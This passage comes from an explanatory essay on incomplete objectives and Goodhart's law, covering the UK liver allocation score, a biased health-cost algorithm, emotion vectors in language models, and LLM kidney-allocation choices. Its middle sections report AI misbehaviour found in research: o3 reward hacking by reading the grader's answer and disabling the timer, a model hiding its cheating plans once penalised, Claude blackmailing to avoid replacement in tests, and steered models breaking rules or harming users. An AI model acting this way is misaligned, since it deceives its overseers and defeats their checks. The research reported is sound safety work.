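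Their results also show that a Markov reward cannot express most instructions about what a program could have done, such as "always be able to return to the start". It generally cannot express caution about the total either, like the caution in the square-root scale on which treatment A beat treatment B.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, consider constraints that apply only in some contexts. Suppose a hospital's AI system can share a patient's record or withhold it. Sharing it scores 9 for helpfulness and 5 for exposure of private information, while withholding it scores 3 and 0. The request may come from the patient's surgeon, who should get the record, or from her employer, who should not. If the scores are the same in both cases, any fixed weighting of them will give both people the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them.

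The proof is sound, but it has little to do with weighting. Any formula that uses only those two scores would fail, because it has no information about who is asking. Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score can work once the designers have included the relevant context. They also hold that some trade-offs are illegitimate, and that no amount of helpfulness makes up for a breach of privacy, but their proof doesn't establish this moral claim. The harder practical problem is to list every kind of context that matters before it comes up.

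### Keeping the scores separate

Multi-objective methods postpone the adding up. They give each option a separate score for each objective, then discard any option that another matches or beats on every objective and beats on at least one. The options that survive form the Pareto front. Suppose a health service has four plans for new clinics:

| Plan | Lives saved (0–10) | Fairness between regions (0–10) |
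|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 3 |
| Q | 6 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 8 |
| S | 5 | 4 |

Q beats S on both counts, so S can be ruled out without comparing lives with fairness. Choosing among P, Q and R requires a further rule. Adding the scores with equal weights selects P, choosing the plan whose lower score is highest selects Q, and putting fairness first selects R. Setting a minimum for fairness and then saving as many lives as possible selects P if the minimum is 3, Q if it is 5 and R if it is 6.

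Plan Q is a reasonable compromise, but no weighted sum will select it, because P beats it whenever lives have more than a third of the weight and R beats it whenever they have less than half. A defender of weighted sums could point out that tossing a coin between P and R gives average scores of 6.5 and 5.5, both better than Q's. But people in the regions will get whichever plan wins the toss, and may care more about that than about the average.

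Another approach derives duties from reasons without scoring outcomes. In Dargasz's *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a simulated delivery robot must cross a bridge without knocking anyone into the river, and must rescue people who have fallen in. It learns from a "moral judge" which facts create duties and which duty comes first when they conflict. The robot can then give a reason for leaving its parcel to save someone, which is more informative than a reward total. But the judge sets the order of priority, just as whoever picks the rule decides between P, Q and R.

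## What goes wrong when the function leaves something out?

A rule for choosing between clinic plans can weigh lives saved against fairness only if someone has scored the plans on both. If nobody scores how far patients have to travel, no rule will take distance into account, and a planner who works hard to raise the other two scores may close the clinics that patients can reach.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of teachers who prepare pupils for a particular exam at the expense of their understanding. Scientists whose careers depend on the number of papers they publish may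 also split their work into fragments. People can do this without cheating, by shifting their effort towards what is measured.

### Ten hours a week

Suppose a school divides ten hours a week between exam practice (x) and all other teaching (y). The true value of the week to the pupils is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra hour of either kind is therefore worth less than the one before, and having almost none of one kind is very bad. The government rewards the school only for exam results, which rise with x.

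| Exam practice (rewarded) | Other teaching (ignored) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

As the school goes from two hours of practice to five, the exam results and the true value rise together. An inspector who evaluated the policy at that point would find the pupils better off and might reasonably recommend more practice. Beyond five hours, every extra hour does harm. At eight hours the pupils are only as well off as they were at two, and at 9.9 they are much worse off, although their exam results are the best yet. Only the true value, in the second column, shows the decline, and nobody is measuring it.

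The loss may also take a long time to appear. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells James Scott's account of eighteenth-century German forestry, in which foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became the world standard for the next century. But the soil deteriorated without the varied plants and leaf litter, and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. The damage took several generations to become visible.

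### When an omission is bound to be costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this kind of loss is inevitable. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot a reward based on only some of them.

They prove that if the robot's changes eventually settle down, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. The robot doesn't need to be hostile to the missing attribute, just as the school isn't hostile to music lessons.

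Their main theorem says when the person will end up worse off, by as much as one cares to name. It needs these assumptions:

- The reward leaves out at least one attribute and never changes.
- The robot raises the reward as far as it can go.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, so no amount of one good can make up for unlimited losses of another.
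- At least one missing attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.

Under these assumptions it doesn't matter which attributes the designers reward or what method the robot uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that ranks content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. The overall value rises, levels off and then falls, as it does whichever two attributes they reward.

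The last assumption is easy to overlook. If the law guaranteed pupils four hours of other teaching, the school would stop at six hours of practice. The true value there is 3.18, which is below the best possible value but above the starting value. An incomplete reward can therefore still do some good if something else protects what it leaves out.

The summary of the paper's reviews from the machine learning conference where it appeared, NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), mentions a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. The concern is reasonable because real organisations seldom pursue one target without limit and sometimes change it when people complain. We also can't tell from the theorem how soon the loss will come. The program behind the flash crash ignored price and did its damage in minutes, while the foresters had a century of success.

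### Five years of benefit

In March 2018 the UK introduced a national formula for offering many of its donated livers. Before then, each liver went to a transplant centre in the donor's area, and the centre offered it according to need. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the new scheme was expected to gain more years of life from the livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

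The formula gives each patient a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the patient's predicted survival with the liver on offer minus the predicted survival without a transplant. However, NHS Blood and Transplant counts both over only five years. Two imaginary patients show what this does:

| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 1 year | 4 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 12 years | 34 years |
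| Full benefit | 11 years | 30 years |
| Benefit within five years | 4 years | 1 year |

The younger patient gains far more from the liver, but nearly all of the gain comes after the formula has stopped counting.

The predictions for real patients follow the same pattern. Among people assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, those aged 60 or over were about as ill, on standard measures of liver disease, as those aged 25 to 49. The formula predicted that the typical older patient would live 263 days without a transplant and the typical younger patient 861 days. With a transplant, it predicted nearly the same survival for both, 1,599 and 1,573 days. The median score was therefore higher for the older group, at 1,317 compared with 706. An older patient could score high enough for a likely offer while still too well to qualify for a transplant, but many younger patients had to be severely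 ill to score that high.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that the five-year cap defeats much of the formula's purpose. Most patients survive at least five years after a transplant, so the benefit of surgery looks similar for nearly everyone, and the score mainly measures how soon a patient would die without it. The developers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned that the cap would underestimate the benefit to younger people.

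BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that even under the old system, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days.

The scheme achieved some of its aims. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that patients lived longer after joining the list. Later results are less consistent. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list has varied between 6% and 12% since the launch, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The pandemic and the supply of livers also affect these figures,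 so they don't isolate the effect of the formula.

Officials at first defended the aim. NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told the BBC that the service had to prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change to help one group would disadvantage another. This is true while livers are scarce, but it is no reason to prefer the existing split, especially since the five-year limit came from the data available.

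NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the formula in 2022, partly because it had wrongly predicted that cancer improved a patient's chances of surviving without a transplant. Patients with cancer had rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The revision fixed that problem and kept the five-year cap.

A full review followed in 2025. *NLOS* is a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. According to this response, the draft recommended a score based on need, including quality of life as well as the risk of death, and said the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted factor. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and the work was moving to implementation. Younger patients were therefore still under the old scheme at the start of 2026.

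The recommended score would not simply extend the count beyond five years, because counting a whole lifetime would favour the young so strongly that many patients over 60 might never receive an offer. A score based on need avoids this but gives up the original aim of gaining as many years of life as possible, and more data would not have settled which of the two to prefer.

### Cost in place of need

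While the liver score measured roughly the right thing for too short a time, an algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 measured the wrong thing. American health systems used it to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help, such as more attention from nurses, but it ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost over the following year.

Cost understated Black patients' need, although it is a tempting proxy because sick people generally use more care and insurers already record what they spend. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. Among patients scoring at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients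 had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its inputs or accuracy would have revealed nothing wrong. Making it better at predicting costs would not have helped.

Changing the target helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions of the algorithm on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. The number of conditions is also a proxy, since it depends on doctors having diagnosed them, but it is closer to the programme's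 purpose than cost is.

### A program that stopped the clock

An AI system can also exploit the measure it is given, which nobody was doing with the liver score or the cost algorithm. In reward hacking, the system finds a way to score well on the measure without doing what its designers intended. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a clear case in June 2025 involving o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models.

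METR asked o3 to write a program that performed a calculation as fast as possible. A scoring program checked the answer and measured the time. o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that instead of calculating it faster. The code also disabled a step that the timer needed to measure the true time.

METR found reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a larger set. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. o3 answered no all ten times METR asked whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, so explaining the designers' intentions more clearly would probably not have been enough to prevent it.

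### Repairing a fixed objective

The obvious remedy is to add what is missing, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a method for doing so. Designers list their objectives and keep asking why each one matters until they reach the fundamental ones. They then find measurable proxies for each, preferably several, so that a program can't easily exploit them all at once. They set the weights by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary outcomes.

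This would probably have caught the five-year cap, because someone would have asked why five years mattered. But the method depends on every objective having measurable proxies, and its advice is to redefine any that doesn't. Redefining an objective may remove the part that was hard to measure from the function. And Heylighen thinks that people are not even aware of most of the values they use.

If we add a missing term to the function, the system may learn to game that term too. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalising a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

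Designers could instead optimise less hard. In the school example, any amount of exam practice between two and eight hours is better than the starting point, so a school that made only a modest change would be safe. But the school can't tell how much practice is too much without looking at the other teaching.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must leave every unmentioned attribute as it is. This is safe but can be useless. If the school already uses all ten hours, with eight for other teaching, the robot cannot add any practice. If the school uses only seven, with two for practice and five for other teaching, the robot can spend the three spare hours on practice and raise the true value from 2.30 to 3.22. They also accept that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

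Their other proposal is to keep revising the reward. With two hours of practice and eight of other teaching, a little more practice adds value at a rate of 1/2 per hour and a little more of the other teaching adds 1/8, so the school should reward practice. At five hours each, both rates are 1/5, and the school should stop rewarding practice. Revising the reward works if the robot doesn't waste resources and people can respond before it has changed the world too much. The liver scheme did not meet the second condition, since PSC Support reports that some agreed changes had waited more than five years.

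The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), proposes that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first, and the user allows the action only if it would be good, the average value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

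The advantage of asking depends on the user's judgement. If the user judges correctly with probability q, asking is worth 10q − 4, so it is better than acting at once only when q is above 0.6. A machine that is already certain also gains nothing by asking.

Russell's proposal doesn't remove the problem of omissions, because the machine's range of possibilities still has to include the right ones. A liver program with an uncertain weighting between waiting-list deaths and five-year survival would still leave out survival after the fifth year. But if it referred a surprising ranking to a doctor, the doctor might notice what was missing.

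Appeals let the people affected supply information that the function leaves out. The UK has a national panel for patients who fall outside the usual criteria for a liver transplant. It approved 128 of 149 appeals, and 90% of the adults who then received a transplant were alive five years later. The usual criteria alone would have excluded many people who did well.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* (June 2025) states that people can challenge the information behind their ranking on the waiting list and that clinicians make the final decision. But clinicians decide only whether to accept a liver that the formula has offered, which doesn't help a patient who never gets an offer. The review later that year still recommended an appeals process for priority on the list. And appeals help only people who know that a formula has turned them down. A patient whom the American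 cost algorithm passed over would probably never have heard of the algorithm.

Another approach is to teach an AI system the reasons for good behaviour as well as giving it examples to match. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate audits, much as Goodhart's law would predict. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. It also helped to train on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

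This is encouraging because the training cases were quite unlike the test. But researchers still have to measure whether the reasons had any effect, and a model could learn to do well on those measures too. The reasons a model has absorbed are also harder to inspect than a formula.

### Can we correct a function more easily than a person?

Defenders of formulas can reply that people found these omissions because somebody had written the function down. A commentary from the BMJ argues that organ allocation algorithms are useful partly because we have to state our values and decide how much weight to give each one. Human judgement also leaves things out, but nobody can rerun a thousand doctors' decisions with a different definition of need, the way Obermeyer and colleagues reran the cost algorithm. Young adults already waited longer when British transplant centres made the choice, and there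 was no formula in which anyone could find the cause and change it.

An outsider can also test a formula without understanding all of it. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old waiting for a liver, learned how the score treated younger patients from an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. Researchers exposed the score's mistake about cancer by comparing its predictions for patients with and without the disease.

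This is a good defence, but a formula that people can inspect may still go uncorrected for years. Narayanan and colleagues report that Meredith discovered the score by accident, and that when she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. Officials had publicised the list of patient and donor characteristics that went into the formula, but the main problem was what it predicted. In April 2025, ten years after the patient group's warning, charities were still asking in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) for independent experts to review the calculation and officials to share it openly.

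An omission in a national formula also affects patients across the country, whereas one doctor's oversight affects only that doctor's patients. In the UK, human judgement partly made up for the omission, because transplant centres could still decide who received livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which the scheme did not cover. PSC Support says this allowed doctors to help some of the patients the score disadvantaged, and it wants centres to keep that freedom until a new formula has proved fair.

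## Are today's AI systems free of emotion?

The liver formula has no emotions, since it is only a set of equations that statisticians fitted to patient records. We can't assume the same of the large language models behind today's chatbots, because they learn how to behave mostly from text that people wrote, and people often write about their emotions. Even so, people who argue about reason and emotion often treat AI systems as emotionless, like Mr Spock.

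### Why a model would represent emotions

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of stories, conversations and news. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, argue that representing emotions helps the model make these predictions. A frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

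Developers then train the model to play an assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. When the assistant is running out of time, the model may therefore portray it much as it would portray a desperate character in a novel.

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. They reported functional emotions, which are internal states that shape behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything. Their method had four steps:

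1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each about a character with that emotion.
2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each point in the text.
3. They averaged the activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The difference is that emotion's vector.
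4. They removed from each vector the main patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

Suppose the list had only three numbers, averaging (5, 2, 1) over the stories about desperation and (3, 2, 2) over all the emotions. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0, −1), which would be the "desperate" vector before the fourth step. Researchers can measure how active this pattern is while the model does something else. They can also add some of the vector to the model's activity, which they call steering. If that activity were (4, 1, 3), adding half of the vector would change it to (5, 1, 2.5). If the model then behaves differently, the pattern can influence behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

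The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a life-threatening level, although only the number in the message had changed.

Steering also changed the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then used its choices to rate the activities the way chess players are rated. Steering toward "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering toward "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with an equally rated one would win about 77% after the increase, or 15% after the decrease.

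### Blackmail under pressure

In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. A shorter account for general readers, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes what steering did:

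| Steering | Result |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More blackmail |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Less "calm" | Some especially extreme replies |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |
| Moderately more "anger" | More blackmail |
| Much more "anger" | The model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage |

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation raised the blackmail rate to 72%. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the same figure but attributes it to adding "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. It also reports that steering the opposite way reduced the rate to 0%.

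The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating, a form of reward hacking. Jhaveri and colleagues report that steering the model towards desperation raised the rate of cheating from 5% to 70%.

Reducing "calm" also led to more cheating, and the model's written reasoning contained outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but sometimes the reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no visible sign of panic.

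A Stoic would expect desperation to make decisions worse. The result for "nervous" suggests that emotion can also make them better, because nervousness seems to have restrained the model, much as a gut reaction stops most people from pushing the stranger off the footbridge. The benefit of "calm" doesn't show that a decider is better off without emotion, because calm is also an emotional state, as Yudkowsky argued.

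The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail. Steering can also push a model into stronger states than any it reaches by itself, and Jhaveri and colleagues accept that natural states have weaker effects. In one experiment they describe, models steered along a "pain" vector chose to harm the user in 25% to 75% of trials, but they never did so when a situation activated the same vector naturally.

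They also found an effect that occurred naturally. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of Google's model Gemma 3 27B, it scored higher on several measures of frustration and broke more rules. The rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. They call these results preliminary.

Attempts to repeat Anthropic's work have had mixed results on smaller models. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction could increase or decrease blackmail in Gemma 3 12B. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* describes a reproduction on Llama 3.1 8B that met 9 of 11 criteria, but steering moved the model the wrong way.

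Some failures to find emotion representations may come from looking in the wrong part of a model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a 24-layer model in which the vectors for different emotions were fairly distinct halfway through, with an average similarity of 0.36, but almost identical near the beginning (0.96) and at the end (0.93).

### Emotions, or knowledge about emotions?

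None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues say. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) distinguishes what a state is like for the system from what the state causes, and steering tests only what it causes. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting mood. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters to the next few words, so when Claude writes a story they track the character's emotions, and they may return to tracking the assistant's when the story ends.

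The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude's emotions are even functional. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, where the emotion vectors alter the output just as any other feature of the context would. They also point out that brain scans have not found one consistent pattern for each human emotion, so they think a reliable "fear" vector looks more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

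The argument from brain scans is weaker, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector for each emotion however much the individual cases vary. The argument about reorganisation is harder to answer, and it depends partly on how much a state must do to count as an emotion. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions?* gives a more favourable account, comparing Claude's states to the anxiety that makes a student revise for an exam.

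Later work has found that such a state can at least have lasting effects. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Each model then reread the passages, and the researchers steered it towards a good or bad state only while it read about one of the zones. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The text was the same whichever way they had steered, but in five of the seven models the choice shifted towards a zone linked with a good state and away from one linked with a bad state. The effect was nearly absent in a model trained only to predict text, and emerged mainly when developers trained the model to favour the better of two answers.

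However, the effect was about as strong when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya. The models seem to have marked the zone as good or bad rather than stored a memory of how they themselves had felt. Similarly, a person may avoid a hotel because a friend had a miserable stay there.

Berg and Kaiser also gave one model a tool for removing the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 7% under random changes to its activity. In one conversation, it used the tool while writing that it had no personal experiences. Training shapes what models write about themselves, so that denial is poor evidence either way.

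### A running estimate of how things are going

If emotions help people decide, AI researchers might want to build something that does the same job. In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had read about a man who lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man still did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what emotions correspond to in machine learning, Sutskever answered "some kind of a value function thing".

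A value function estimates how well things will go from the current situation. Suppose a chess program loses a game after 40 moves. If it learns only from the final result, it has the same evidence against every move and may need many more games to find the mistake. But if its value function put its chance of winning at 60% before move 12 and 20% after it, the program can learn from that move immediately. Fear might similarly alert someone to a bad investment long before the money is gone.

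Sutskever thinks evolution built emotions into the human value function, and that they work in so many situations because they are simple. They can also mislead people, and his example is hunger, which is a poor guide where food is plentiful, though he wasn't sure hunger counts as an emotion.

He added that a program without a value function can do everything it could do with one, "just more slowly". He was talking about training, where being slower means using more computing time. In an emergency, a slow decision may come too late, and Damasio makes a similar argument about people without somatic markers. But a fast estimate doesn't require feeling, since a chess program's value function is only arithmetic.

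The comparison also leaves out Hume's idea that passions supply our ends. A value function can't do this, because something else has to define the reward. An excellent value function for the liver scheme would predict five-year benefit accurately but leave out any benefit after the fifth year.

The anecdote is weak support. Sutskever told it from memory and didn't name the patient. If he meant Elliot, some details are wrong, because Elliot had a tumour and got stuck on paperwork. Even in Elliot's well-documented case, it is unclear whether losing emotion caused the bad decisions.

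Patel also asked whether a model might acquire such an estimate just by learning to predict text. Sutskever thought it possible but not obvious. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov report some evidence that this happens. They trained models in a maze where emotionally neutral symbols, such as a ruler and a card index, brought reward or punishment, then extracted one vector for reward and one for punishment. On unrelated tasks, steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers, refuse requests and backtrack excessively. It had these effects even in models that had not been trained in the maze, so the maze training had apparently drawn on something already present in the models.

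*How's it going?*, Han's summary of the work, adds that the reward vector was more active on correct answers to maths questions than on incorrect ones, even at the same level of confidence. The vector seems to estimate how well things are going, but it isn't yet clear whether it predicts future reward, as a value function does. When a reader asked whether the vectors track the total reward of a path through the maze, Han didn't know.

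### Who gets the kidney?

A model that has absorbed human emotion from text may still choose differently from people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving nine language models pairs of imaginary patients who needed the same kidney and comparing the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are all old now.

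When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models' choices mostly matched most people's, which favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker. The match was weaker when patients differed in how many dependants they had. Most people favoured the patient with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer.

The models also combined considerations differently from people. In one experiment, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but could prefer an older patient to a young one who drank often and had had cancer. Four models instead gave one factor strict priority, like the rule that kept the ambulance at its station. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0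 Flash always chose the one who drank less.

In harder cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and the hours a patient would work after the transplant, while people cared more about time already spent waiting. The study can't show who was right when they disagreed, because members of the public may be wrong, for example, to penalise drinkers.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. People went against the majority in 17% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. This is weak evidence about hesitation, because repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering repeatedly than like a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues therefore tested hesitation directly by adding an option to toss a coin. People used it in nearly all the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve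 the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

### Is hesitation a defect?

Simple formulas predicted better than clinicians because they were consistent, but they predicted things that somebody could later check. No later event will show which patient should have had the kidney, so the formulas' success is not evidence that a program that never wavers would choose better than people.

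Some of the models' preferences were also less stable than they appeared. Describing the second patient first changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in five of 14 scenarios. Asking the questions in a different order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's in six, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's never changed. Nearly all of these reversals involved patients with different numbers of dependants. If a model's answer depends on which patient comes first, its choice is effectively arbitrary, however firmly it is stated.

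Human hesitation isn't always a sign of good judgement. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news release (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may hesitate because they don't want to be the one who decides. Damasio's patient spent half an hour trying to choose between two appointments that were about equally good. A donated kidney also deteriorates while people deliberate. Hesitation is most useful when it makes someone look for a missing fact or refer the case to people who must give reasons. A coin toss prompts neither, though it may be the fairest method when the patients don't differ in any important way.

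A program can flag some hard choices without feeling anything. Suppose it scores two patients at 71 and 70, and its scores are typically wrong by about 5 points. It could report that the scores are too close to call and refer the decision to a panel. But this check detects only uncertainty about the score. If the program ignores dependants, it might score one patient at 90 and the other, a single parent of three, at 60. It would then recommend the first without flagging the case, though many people would find the choice hard. A person may feel uneasy about such a choice before working out what the score leaves out.

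Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach four small models to hesitate, by training them on about 4,000 decisions by 132 people. When the only options were the two patients, training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. When people could also toss a coin, the trained models began to do so too, but not reliably in the same cases. More than 60% of their tosses came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person had tossed. Some mismatch was unavoidable, because different people hesitate over different cases and the models had no information about who was answering.

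## Should a machine without feelings decide who lives?

People choosing between two kidney patients can refer a hard case to a panel, but a soldier at a checkpoint may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a lost family. Fear or rage can make him kill the family, and pity can make him hold his fire, so war is an important case for both sides of the argument about emotion.

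### Soldiers without anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist whose research the US Army has helped to fund, makes the best-known case for armed robots in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He does not expect robots to be perfect, but he thinks they could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure what it is looking at. It need not feel the anger, fear or frustration that lead soldiers to commit crimes. It also need not force new information to fit what it already expects, as people under stress tend to do. His other reasons, such as better sensors and faster processing, have little to do with emotion, and soldiers could benefit from the same equipment.

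Arkin supports the point about anger with a US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10% admitted to hitting or kicking civilians or destroying their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought that civilians deserved dignity and respect, and well over a third thought torture should be allowed in some circumstances. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the Army's announcement of the results, reports that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

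The survey doesn't show that anger caused the abuse. Soldiers who had seen more combat were also more likely to mistreat civilians, and combat presumably makes people angry. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied one brigade in Iraq and found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it after they controlled for combat.

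The same study suggests a simpler remedy than replacing soldiers. Officers spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing ethical problems with their troops, using clips from war films such as *Platoon*. The share of surveyed soldiers who said they had damaged property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% afterwards, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers may have learned from the training which answers to give. But soldiers across Iraq had admitted to about as much property damage in 2007 as in 2006, so the problem didn't seem to be disappearing by itself.

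Arkin's own design includes a functional emotion. *Moral Emotions for Robots* describes software that gives an armed robot a mathematical model of guilt. If an attack does more damage than expected, the simulated guilt changes the robot's behaviour to make a repeat less likely. Arkin has demonstrated this only in simulation. It also has an obvious weakness as a safeguard, because it takes effect only after the robot has done the damage.

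### What compassion prevents

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that compassion makes soldiers reluctant to kill civilians and that machines would lack this restraint. In its example, a mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two others with guns. The report also warned that a dictator could send machines against his own people without worrying that they would refuse to fire.

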